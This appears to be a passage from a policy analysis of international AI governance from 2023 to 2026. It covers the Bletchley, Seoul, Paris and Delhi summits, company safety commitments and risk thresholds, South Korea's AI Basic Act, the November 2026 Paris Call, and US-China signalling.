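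Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba said in December 2024 that Japan's legal system for AI would be "a model for the world". *Japan's Hiroshima AI Process* (Ema, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) similarly presents the code and its reporting framework as a "third way" between the EU's binding law and the American market-driven approach. Both descriptions are in some tension with the aim of interoperability, because a third way is another model for countries to choose. Governments that choose it may decide that they need no binding law, the outcome European officials feared in 2023.

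Japan may also struggle to run the voluntary system it is offering. CSIS points out that Japanese civil servants usually stay for their whole careers, so the government hires few specialists from outside, and that only the economy and communications ministries have much expertise in AI. Under a voluntary system, officials depend on what companies choose to tell them, and they need enough technical knowledge to notice when an answer is incomplete.

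## How the UK and South Korea used AI summits to gain influence

Japan could work through the G7, which it chaired in 2023. The UK and South Korea held no such chair that year and, like Japan, lacked the largest AI companies and a market comparable to the EU's. They relied on convening power, the influence a host gains by choosing the guests, the agenda and the text that the guests sign.

The host of an AI summit chooses the guests and so decides whose views count there. Its agenda determines which risks other governments spend months preparing to discuss. The host also usually writes the first draft of the closing statement, so a guest who dislikes it must negotiate changes or publicly refuse to sign. A mid-sized country can do all of this. But guests can sign the statement and then not act on it, and the next host can choose a different agenda.

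The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and put the risks of frontier AI first. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* says the UK had "considerable license" to fit the agenda to its own AI goals, and that the next hosts, South Korea and France, could expect the same. France later used that freedom to move the summits away from safety.

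### Why the UK wanted to host

The UK left the EU in 2020, so it had no vote on the EU AI Act, though British companies that sell in Europe must follow it. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the London think tank the Institute for Government, Gill writes that a post-Brexit UK would naturally want to offer "a flexible, imaginative alternative to a rules-bound EU". He adds that this alternative has less practical influence now that the UK is outside the larger trading bloc.

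Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in June 2023 that he wanted the UK to be the home of global AI safety regulation. On 26 October, a week before the summit, he said his government would not rush to regulate AI because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The two statements are compatible if the UK meant to lead by testing models and gathering experts, and to legislate once it knew more.

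British regulators were comfortable waiting for new legislation. CSIS quotes Gill Whitehead of Ofcom, the communications regulator, as saying that many uses of generative AI already fell under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines set as a share of global turnover. She accepted that legislation might have to fill gaps later.

Gill also thought Sunak had "one eye on his legacy". He was struck by how deferential Sunak was when he interviewed Elon Musk on Musk's social network after the summit, even seeking Musk's approval for the decision to invite China. Sunak probably needed Musk to come more than Musk needed the invitation, which would have limited what Sunak could ask of him.

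### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of intent. They agreed to identify shared safety risks and called on frontier developers to commit to testing, transparency and accountability. The Logic reported from the summit in *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network* that nearly 30 governments also backed a scientific network to monitor advances in AI.

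The companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. CSIS counts seven leading labs, from France, the UK and the United States, that promised access to the UK's new AI Safety Institute. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* counts four developers, three of which had reportedly not yet given access by late April 2024. Unlike at the White House, the companies probably did not all sign one public document, which would explain why the counts differ.

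This agreement still went further than the White House commitments in one respect, because the companies agreed to let a government body do some of the testing. No US president created a general scheme of this kind by order until June 2026, when President Trump introduced a voluntary review.

Gill lists several other results. The UK made its institute permanent. Governments agreed to an international panel on frontier AI risk, modelled on the UN's climate panel, and to a "State of the Science" report under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with a UK secretariat. They also agreed to hold more summits in other countries. Gill thought that two weeks earlier this package would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible.

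The report and the future summits did at least as much for British influence as the declaration. Officials in London would help write the report that other governments read before each meeting, and the UK would co-host the next summit.

### Washington's announcements in the same week

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. At the signing, Vice President Kamala Harris said the administration intended its domestic actions to serve as a model for international action.

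On the first day of the summit, Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute in a speech at the US Embassy in London. It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had written the AI Risk Management Framework. The UK formally launched its own institute the next day, though Sunak had announced it a week earlier. Harris also questioned the host's agenda, arguing that AI safety should cover more than catastrophic harms. If an elderly man loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, she said, that is an existential threat to him.

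The US and UK governments also gained from each other. Harris's presence helped make the summit look important, and the summit gave her an international audience. CSIS describes the two countries' institutes as complementary, with the American one writing technical guidance that federal agencies could use in their rules and the British one doing research for everyone.

But Biden could also order American developers to report their safety tests, while Sunak could only request such reports. Gill writes that the UK's hopes of global leadership "were humoured as much as embraced", and that its influence on AI may already have peaked. CSIS doubted that the UK could act as an independent arbiter, because its security policy, research and commercial interests were so close to those of the United States.

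### What South Korea gained as co-host

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, largely online. On the first day, leaders from the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, Singapore and South Korea agreed the Seoul Declaration, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). South Korea is not a member of the G7, where Japan had agreed the Hiroshima code seven months earlier. By co-hosting, South Korea joined the G7 governments as an equal, and the declaration was named after its capital.

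South Korea could also widen the agenda. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes the two summits as advancing "AI safety, innovation, and inclusivity", a broader list than the UK had started with. Adding innovation suited South Korea, which makes memory chips and has its own AI developers.

At Bletchley, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called for an international AI organisation under the UN, but the Seoul summit did not create one. South Korea also had to share the credit for the summit with the UK. When Computer Weekly asked about the results, the British technology department called the company pledges a "historic first" and evidence of the UK's continuing role. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Sunak presented the pledges as a precedent for global standards.

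### The 16 companies and where they came from

South Korea's best claim to influence is the list of companies that made the Seoul commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text of the commitments.

| Country | Companies | Already in the White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | All except xAI |
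| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | Neither |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | Neither |
| Canada | Cohere | Yes |
| France | Mistral AI | No |
| China | Zhipu AI | No |

Naver runs South Korea's main search engine and trains its own language models. G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group, and the Technology Innovation Institute is an Abu Dhabi research centre that publishes the Falcon models. No Japanese or British company signed, although Google's main AI lab, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London.

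Seven of the 16 signers had made no promises to the White House, and six of those seven came from outside the United States. Before making new promises, all 16 affirm a list of current best practices, which are the eight White House promises in their original order.

The G7 had turned the American promises into guidance in 2023. In Seoul, companies from South Korea, France, the Emirates and China accepted them by name. This is the clearest case of the American list spreading abroad. The United States got its text adopted at a summit that South Korea and the UK hosted, and the hosts received the publicity.

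The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that officials had also added more organisations to the list by 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit.

### Risk thresholds and published frameworks

The new promises concern severe risks. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. According to the text, a framework has to explain how the company will do four things:

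1. Assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduces it, and monitor how close the model is to them.
3. Choose and apply safeguards that keep the risk below the thresholds.
4. Follow a set procedure when a model reaches a threshold, which includes not developing or releasing the model at all if no safeguard is good enough.

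A company might set its threshold at a model that could guide someone without scientific training through making a known pathogen. If tests show a new model can do this, the company must add safeguards and check that they work. If the safeguards fail, it must not release the model.

The Seoul commitments are much more specific than the White House ones, which had no thresholds and no deadline. Outsiders could check on a fixed date whether a framework existed, and could read it to judge whether the thresholds made sense, since the text says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

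The companies kept a lot of discretion, though. Each one sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold information that is too commercially sensitive. The commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company whose models trail the leaders could argue it has nothing to assess.

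Anthropic published such a framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit. South Korea and the UK persuaded 13 other companies to promise what these three were already doing. That was a real achievement for the hosts, though a smaller one than inventing the method.

Governments could have made the thresholds less dependent on the companies. On the second day of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds before the French summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Examples of severe risks included help with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. The French summit produced no shared thresholds.

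The frameworks also spread through the EU code of practice, published in 2025. Its safety chapter requires signers to write a safety framework and define which levels of systemic risk they consider acceptable. A company can therefore use a document much like the one it promised in Seoul to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. The EU's drafters may have borrowed the idea directly from the companies, but by then all the leading developers the code was meant for had promised such a framework, which must have made the requirement easier to accept.

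### South Korea's binding AI law

South Korea's quick move to legislate suggests that it did not promote pledges out of dislike for binding rules. Its National Assembly passed a comprehensive AI law, usually called the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024, seven months after the summit. The law took effect on 22 January 2026.

The law is partly industrial policy and supports data centres, training data and AI companies. It also sets three kinds of binding rules. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label what it produces. Companies whose systems are used for "high-impact" purposes must manage risks, keep documents, provide human oversight and, as far as possible, explain the systems' results. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life.

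| | South Korea's AI Basic Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Uses with the heaviest duties | "High-impact" uses, such as hiring, lending, health care and energy | "High-risk" uses, a similar list |
| Start of those duties | January 2026 | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Banned uses | None | Several |
| Threshold for the largest models | 10^26 operations in training | 10^25 operations in training |
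| Foreign companies | Large ones must appoint a representative in South Korea | Model providers must appoint a representative in the EU |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won, about $20,000 | 7% of worldwide turnover |

South Korea's law is structured much like the EU's. Both sort systems by use, apply to companies abroad and single out the largest models by computing power, though South Korea's higher threshold covers fewer models. South Korea's penalties are much smaller. A fine of $20,000 is trivial for Naver or Google, and the government has said that it will not impose any fines for at least the first year. Officials can also investigate a company and order it to correct a violation, which may matter more than the fine.

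Legal duties for high-impact uses of AI took effect in South Korea almost two years before the EU's equivalent duties, because the EU postponed its rules. South Korea had been unenthusiastic about the EU's approach in 2023, but it later passed a law similar to the EU's.

The summit probably did not prompt South Korea's AI law, because legislators had been working on one long before. A subcommittee approved an earlier bill in February 2023, but it lapsed when the assembly's term ended, a week after the summit. The government collected voluntary promises from foreign and domestic companies while expecting binding rules at home. The summit dealt with severe risks from a few frontier models, and the law deals mostly with ordinary uses of AI, so neither made the other unnecessary.

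The other hosts do not fit a single pattern either. The UK postponed its planned AI bill, while France is subject to the EU AI Act. A preference for voluntary rules describes the UK fairly well, but it poorly explains why countries host summits.

### Display and lasting institutions

Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, published by Carnegie Europe, calls the meetings "summit pageantry". She argues that they often produce only symbolic declarations and non-binding pledges, which let companies choose the guidelines they like, and she suspects that some countries rush to hold events to avoid regulating. She considers the Bletchley summit an essential step towards global norms, but thinks summits should lead to binding agreements.

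The missing risk thresholds are good evidence for her view. Ministers received press coverage for announcing that they aimed to set thresholds by a deadline, then missed it. She also correctly predicted, four months in advance, that the French summit would give less priority to safety.

The safety institutes are the main evidence that the AI summits had a lasting effect. The UK's has operated continuously since 2023 and is now called the AI Security Institute. Its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The American institute was renamed but survived a change of president. South Korea opened its own in November 2024. Canada and the UK agreed that their institutes would work together and presented this as building on the Bletchley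 Declaration, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*.

Unlike a declaration, these bodies can act between summits. On 30 November 2026 the British institute published a letter warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, though the institute was not certain of this. Prime Minister Andy Burnham used the warning in Parliament the same day. The Bengio report has also continued, with an interim version for Seoul and a full one for the summit in France.

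The British institute might well exist without the summits, because it grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government had set up months before Bletchley. The international links between institutes are harder to imagine without them, because governments tend to finish an agreement when they have an occasion to announce it. Some of the display that Csernatoni criticises was therefore probably useful.

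### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host, and changed its name from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit. CSIS interprets the new name as a sign of a shift from AI safety to AI adoption. The Next Web (2024) linked the change to President Emmanuel Macron's wish to make Paris "the city of artificial intelligence". Macron used the event to announce €109 billion of investment.

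The guest list also changed, with people from more than 100 countries attending, according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In it, governments set out priorities such as serving the public interest and narrowing digital divides. *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, a Bloomberg opinion column in Deccan Herald, complains that Bletchley and Seoul had obtained specific testing commitments from companies, while the Paris text has hazy goals such as making AI "trustworthy".

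The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports 58 signatories to the joint declaration on ethical AI, while PressAfrik's *déclaration commune de 61 États sur la nécessité d'une IA «éthique»* reports 61. China, India and the EU signed, but the United States and the UK did not.

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and that the United States wanted international rules that encourage AI. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* suggests another reason, that the Trump administration may have seen the call for inclusive AI as "ideological bias".

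The British refusal is more interesting because the UK had started the series. The government cited the national interest and promised to keep working with France on other initiatives. A spokesperson also said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. Many people suspected that London wanted to please Washington, but the government denied this. The stated reasons are plausible, since the statement largely dropped the subject for which the UK had created the summits. The UK had no say over the text, despite having founded the series, because another host wrote it.

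*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, proposed splitting later summits into two tracks. One would continue the work on frontier AI begun at Bletchley, and the other would develop the Paris theme of AI for the public interest and include more participants. If that failed, RUSI suggested a new forum, citing the 1950s conferences on nuclear energy as a precedent.

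### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit concentrated on access to AI and its benefits for developing countries instead of adopting the two tracks. The United States and the UK had refused to sign the Paris declaration, but both signed the Delhi Declaration, which committed its signatories to very little.

Other countries used the meeting for their own diplomacy, and the host had no control over the deals they made there. Kratsios promoted American AI exports. On 19 February the Canadian and Norwegian ministers met on the margins and agreed to cooperate, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026).

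### The Paris Call, November 2026

Macron returned to AI safety on 9 November 2026, when he brought together about 50 heads of government, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments among the efforts it builds on. Japan, South Korea and the UK can therefore claim some lasting influence on the vocabulary, even though South Korea had no part in this text.

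Developers that sign commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to maintain ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signers commit to building a common framework for evaluations, publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format, and sharing early warnings of serious incidents.

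The Call's provisions on shutdowns, whistleblowers and incidents go beyond what companies promised in Seoul. The Call is weaker on thresholds because it does not require companies to define in advance which risks would make them stop. The French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* casts doubt on whether the Call can be effective without the United States and China.

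The signatories include six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), which reproduces the Canadian government's list, also lists four civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero.

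The Dutch government published a different list of signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits Sakana AI. This list is almost certainly wrong, because dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* names those three countries as participants, not signers, and Japan has confirmed that it did not sign. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) mentions no signature and describes Burnham as offering the AI Security Institute's expertise.

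US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part without signing the Paris Call. Google and Meta did not sign either, though both had made the Seoul commitments and had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier. Only five of the 16 Seoul companies joined, and neither Naver nor Samsung was among them. South Korea and India, which hosted the 2024 and 2026 summits, do not appear on dpa-AFX's list of participating countries.

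No official EU representative appears on that list, although the EU makes many of the rules that bind its members. Three of the six governments that signed belong to the EU, and Norway is adopting the EU AI Act. The Call adds to binding rules that these four already have or will soon have, so they can hardly have signed it to avoid legislation.

Japan stayed out, although Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the meeting that international cooperation was indispensable and that Japan hoped to host an AI summit as soon as possible. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said Tokyo did not want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage, according to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Japan's hope of writing the next text as host gives it a reason not to commit to another government's.

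The same may be true of the UK, which will chair the G20 in 2027. Burnham said in September that Britain's ties to the EU, the United States and China allowed it to act as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Sierra Leone also took part without signing but has announced no summit, so plans to host cannot be the only explanation.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 to agree. He wants humans to keep control of AI systems, developers to be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts to check on them. The AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries.

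The UK is in a stronger position than in 2023, because it can now offer three years of experience testing models as well as an invitation. But the G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the compact on its own, and in September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

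## Showing Western leadership while dealing with China

China could block Burnham's compact because it belongs to the G20. In 2023 the United States and its allies could still choose whether to include China in their AI diplomacy. Washington left it off the list of governments it consulted about its pledges, Japan worked through the G7, which does not include China, and the UK invited China to Bletchley Park. All three governments could call their approach leadership, though in slightly different senses.

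### What leadership relative to China can mean

Some officials wanted democracies to agree among themselves and set an example. Blinken and Raimondo, for instance, warned in July 2023 that AI could become a tool of authoritarians, and the G7 leaders put democratic values into the Hiroshima code. In March 2024 South Korea hosted the Summit for Democracy, a series that Biden had started, with AI on the agenda. Rallying allies like this is easier when China is not taking part. Pledges suit the purpose because governments with very different laws can all endorse them.

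Other officials cared more about who would write the rules. In its May 2023 strategy on technical standards, the White House warned that "strategic competitors" were trying to shape international standards for military and autocratic ends. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was more explicit in a speech the following month, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party could set the rules for AI if the United States did not. A government that wants to prevent this needs a text of its own before other countries commit to a different one. That may explain some of the hurry to agree on the pledges, although public alarm about ChatGPT would explain it too.

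Governments also had to reassure critics at home that pursuing safety would not mean losing the technical lead. In a widely read essay of June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it. Biden's clearest answer to such critics was his October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, which presented safe AI and American leadership as one programme. It also made the US AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026 with one that puts adoption first among its four pillars, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

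One of the 2023 pledges, to guard model weights, already served this purpose. Doing so protects the public from thieves who might misuse the weights, and also protects a company's lead over Chinese competitors.

The aims lead to different decisions about whom to invite. A government that wants to rally democracies would leave China out, one that wants to deny China influence would at least keep it away from the drafting, and one that mainly wants to calm critics at home would avoid any agreement that looked like a concession to Beijing. None of these aims explains why the UK invited China to Bletchley, so the invitation is hard to explain if the pledges were mostly about the contest with China.

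### Costly signals and cheap talk

Governments cannot see each other's intentions, so they watch what a rival is willing to give up. A costly signal is an act that an insincere government would be unwilling to take, while cheap talk is a statement that sincere and insincere governments can make equally easily. In a 1997 article, the political scientist James Fearon described two ways to make a signal costly. A government can tie its hands by making a public promise that it will suffer for breaking, or it can sink costs by spending money it cannot recover, for instance on moving troops.

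Suppose a government gains *G* if its rival believes that it would hold back a dangerous AI model. To signal this, a sincere government gives up *c* and a bluffing one gives up *k*. The signal distinguishes them only if *c* is less than *G* and *k* is greater than *G*, because then only the sincere government gains by sending it. For a pledge without penalties, *c* and *k* are both close to zero, so both kinds of government will make it.

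A rival learns nothing about a government's sincerity from pledges that sincere and bluffing governments would both arrange. Suppose a Chinese official sees a 30% chance that Washington would really stop a dangerous model. After reading such pledges, the official should still think 30%. If the agreement also included foreign inspections, which a sincere government would always accept and a bluffing one would accept a third of the time, an American acceptance should raise the official's estimate to about 56%.

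Another reason the White House commitments were weak signals to Beijing is that seven companies made them, not the US government. The companies promised to test their models, but Biden did not promise China that he would stop one that failed to, and no statute gave him the power to do so.

Export controls on chips gave Chinese officials better evidence of American intentions than the safety pledges did. On 17 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. American chipmakers lost sales, and a government indifferent to the AI race would not have imposed that loss on its own firms.

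A statement can be informative even if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, when both sides gain from the truth. Neither the US nor China wants a terrorist group to get help with a biological weapon, so an American warning about a particular model would be believable in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chose this kind of subject in May 2026, when he said the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

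Pledges can also give a rival useful information. A Chinese researcher can read an American company's published safety framework and see which dangers it tests for. A company can even send a costly signal by itself, as Anthropic did when it gave up sales by withholding its Mythos model from public release so that hackers could not exploit it. A suspicious rival might reply that the model still existed and Americans could use it, so withholding it from the public only partly showed restraint toward China.

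### China's own initiative and its appeal to developing countries

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the United States announced new chip rules. He was speaking in Beijing at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, so most of the visiting leaders came from developing countries.

Much of the initiative would have fitted into a G7 text. China called for AI to remain under human control, for risk-based testing and assessment, and for developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict. In the political passages, however, China declared that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. It also objected to exclusive groups drawn on ideological lines and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. This was plainly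 a complaint about the G7 and the chip rules, although the initiative names no country. China also asked for a larger voice for developing countries and for talks within the UN on an international body to govern AI.

China's initiative answered each American aim. It offered equality regardless of political system, in contrast to Washington's group of democracies. China also wanted the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes, to write the standards that Washington wanted to write with its allies. Like the American pledges, the initiative carries no penalties, and nobody can check whether China follows it.

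Many developing countries care more about getting AI than about regulating it. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, reports that they depend on the United States or China for the technology and prioritize infrastructure, training data and computing power. China therefore built its AI diplomacy around access. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 sponsors.

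A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement at the July 2026 conference. Asia Times (2026) counts partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, which would match if the 29 include China. The organization's headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

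Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, so it does not look like a safety regulator. At the conference, China's planning agency also released a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries and an action plan in which security governance is one of eight areas. A government that joins may get technology and training from China, but may later find it awkward to support rules that China dislikes. Governments that buy Trump's export packages may face the same trade-off with the United States.

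A month before the Shanghai conference, the United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement on AI opportunity at a Washington summit on technology supply chains. Slightly more countries backed it than China's statement, but these numbers are a poor measure of norm-setting because both statements are mainly about growth and access. In 2023, by contrast, the two powers offered competing accounts of safe AI.

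In September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked whether talks with Washington were a sufficient framework for AI governance. He said that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Yet China is also setting up its own organisation, which Tanner and colleagues call an ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure". Beijing might answer that the new body complements the UN, much as the G7 countries say of their own arrangements.

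### The safety commitments of Chinese companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese trade body with close links to the government. They promised to red-team their models, set up safety teams, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about what their models can do.

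The list resembles the White House one so closely that a reader might confuse the two. The Chinese companies accepted an American idea of what a responsible developer does without signing an American text. This is a success of a sort for a government that wants to set norms. It is less useful for displaying leadership over China, because Chinese companies can now present themselves as equally responsible without acknowledging Washington.

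Chinese companies also make these promises in a different setting, because they must already follow binding rules on generative AI. Those rules deal mainly with content and barely cover catastrophic risks. The pledges extend to those risks. As with American companies, outsiders have trouble judging whether Chinese companies keep their pledges, and the officials who could find out have no duty to tell foreigners.

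At a UN agency's summit in Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an international initiative on evaluating foundation models. Tanner and colleagues report that the academy asked organisations worldwide to pool their testing capabilities and benchmarks. The UK and the United States had built their safety institutes around testing, so China is now competing with them in that area too.

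### China at Bletchley

A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak defended his invitation to China, which his predecessor, Liz Truss, had publicly urged him to withdraw. He argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers.

Oxford Analytica's *UK AI Summit will promote some global cooperation* notes that the United States and China both took part in the summit. Raimondo shared the opening stage with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, who repeated Xi's argument that all countries have equal rights to develop AI. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, the EU and others.

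The Bletchley Declaration committed China to little. The governments that signed it accepted no inspections, limits or deadlines, and agreed that their policies might differ with national circumstances. China had called for human control and risk-based testing two weeks earlier, so it could sign without changing anything it did at home.

On the second day, Sunak and a smaller group of "like-minded" governments and companies reached an agreement on testing new models before release. China was not part of it, and neither were Alibaba and Tencent, although both companies attended the summit. Sunak had therefore included China in the statement of concern but excluded it from the practical work, which involved access to the models of American and British laboratories. Most of his critics could probably accept that arrangement.

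The UK's invitation to China fits better with its wish to be a convenor than with the idea that the summit was about rallying democracies. The invitation also gave China some standing as a power whose consent mattered. The UK got Washington and Beijing to sign the same British text, which neither could easily have done as host. It showed leadership by including China, which is nearly the opposite of what Schumer had in mind.

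China's signature also led it to nominate an expert to the panel advising on Bengio's international report on AI safety, so a Chinese scientist contributed to the evidence that governments read before later summits.

### What China did and did not sign at Seoul

Six months later, the Seoul summit produced separate documents for leaders, ministers and companies, which writers describing China's role sometimes confuse. China was not at the leaders' online session on 21 May 2024 and did not sign the Seoul Declaration. It took part in the ministers' session the next day but did not join the 27 countries and the EU that signed the ministerial statement. The only Chinese signatory to any of the documents was Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up with roots in Tsinghua University, which signed the company commitments.

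Ministers had agreed to work toward shared thresholds for severe risks, which would have been more specific than anything in the Bletchley text. China may have objected to that, to joining a process whose leaders had met without it the day before, or to both. It was still willing to discuss AI with the United States. Officials from the two countries had held their first formal meeting on the subject in Geneva a week earlier, though they issued no joint statement.

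Military AI followed a similar pattern. In February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a general call for responsible military use of AI at a conference in The Hague. When South Korea hosted the next conference in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China declined.

Both governments were more willing to support general texts, whoever wrote them, though there are exceptions.

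| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | Co-sponsored | Proposed |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Not present | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Took part, did not sign | Signed |
| UN resolution on AI capacity, July 2024 | Proposed | Co-sponsored |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Signed | Declined |
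| Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Not a signer | Not a signer |

### Zhipu after Seoul

Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among the 16 companies that joined at the summit. Its participation let the hosts call the commitments global and gave them an answer to the objection that Chinese developers would carry on regardless, although Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were all missing. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined after the summit.

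On 15 January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List. American suppliers now need a licence to sell controlled goods such as advanced chips to Zhipu, and officials normally refuse to grant one. The department said that Zhipu was helping to modernise China's military through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

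A Chinese executive could fairly conclude that signing a safety pledge earns no goodwill in Washington. The Seoul commitments were supposed to let a company show that it could be trusted, but the US government, whose companies dominated the list, had just treated one signer as a security threat. The Commerce Department's decision was also a much costlier signal than the commitments, since it took business away from American suppliers.

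The decision has a reasonable defence. In the Seoul text, companies promise to manage severe risks from their models but promise nothing about whom they work for. A developer could keep a model from helping terrorists and still supply an army. Even so, the case shows a limit on using company pledges between rival countries. The pledge and the trade restriction came from separate policies, and both applied to the company. Zhipu did not publish the safety framework it had promised by the Paris summit. It was not the only signer to miss that deadline, so the restriction can't be the whole reason.

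### Whether rivalry produces empty agreements

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, blames the weakness of international AI agreements on the idea that countries are in an AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that officials and companies have come to treat every safety rule as a gift to the enemy, which limits regulation at home and leaves "toothless declarations of principle" abroad. A government fears that a binding rule will slow its own developers while its rival's developers carry on, so it refuses any duty that outsiders could enforce, and negotiators are left with principles that nobody objects to.

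He thinks the fear is also mistaken, because AI capabilities spread too quickly for deregulation to produce a lasting lead. By the measure he cites, the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the benchmark, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind. That lead may matter if a leading company can use its models to speed up its own research.

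According to Chatham House, verifying an agreement on frontier models would probably require outsiders to see confidential model weights and training processes, which China cannot accept. The United States, which hosts most of the leading companies, sees no reason to limit them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. An August 2023 opinion piece in the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, had already warned that American firms could use competition with China as a "convenient excuse" to disregard their White House promises.

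The case for the vague Bletchley declaration is that a stronger text would have had fewer signatures. If the choice was between a vague declaration with China and a detailed one without it, the vague one at least committed both the United States and China to the view that frontier AI is dangerous. Chatham House criticises consensus texts as watered down, but also says they signal a willingness to talk and make later cooperation possible.

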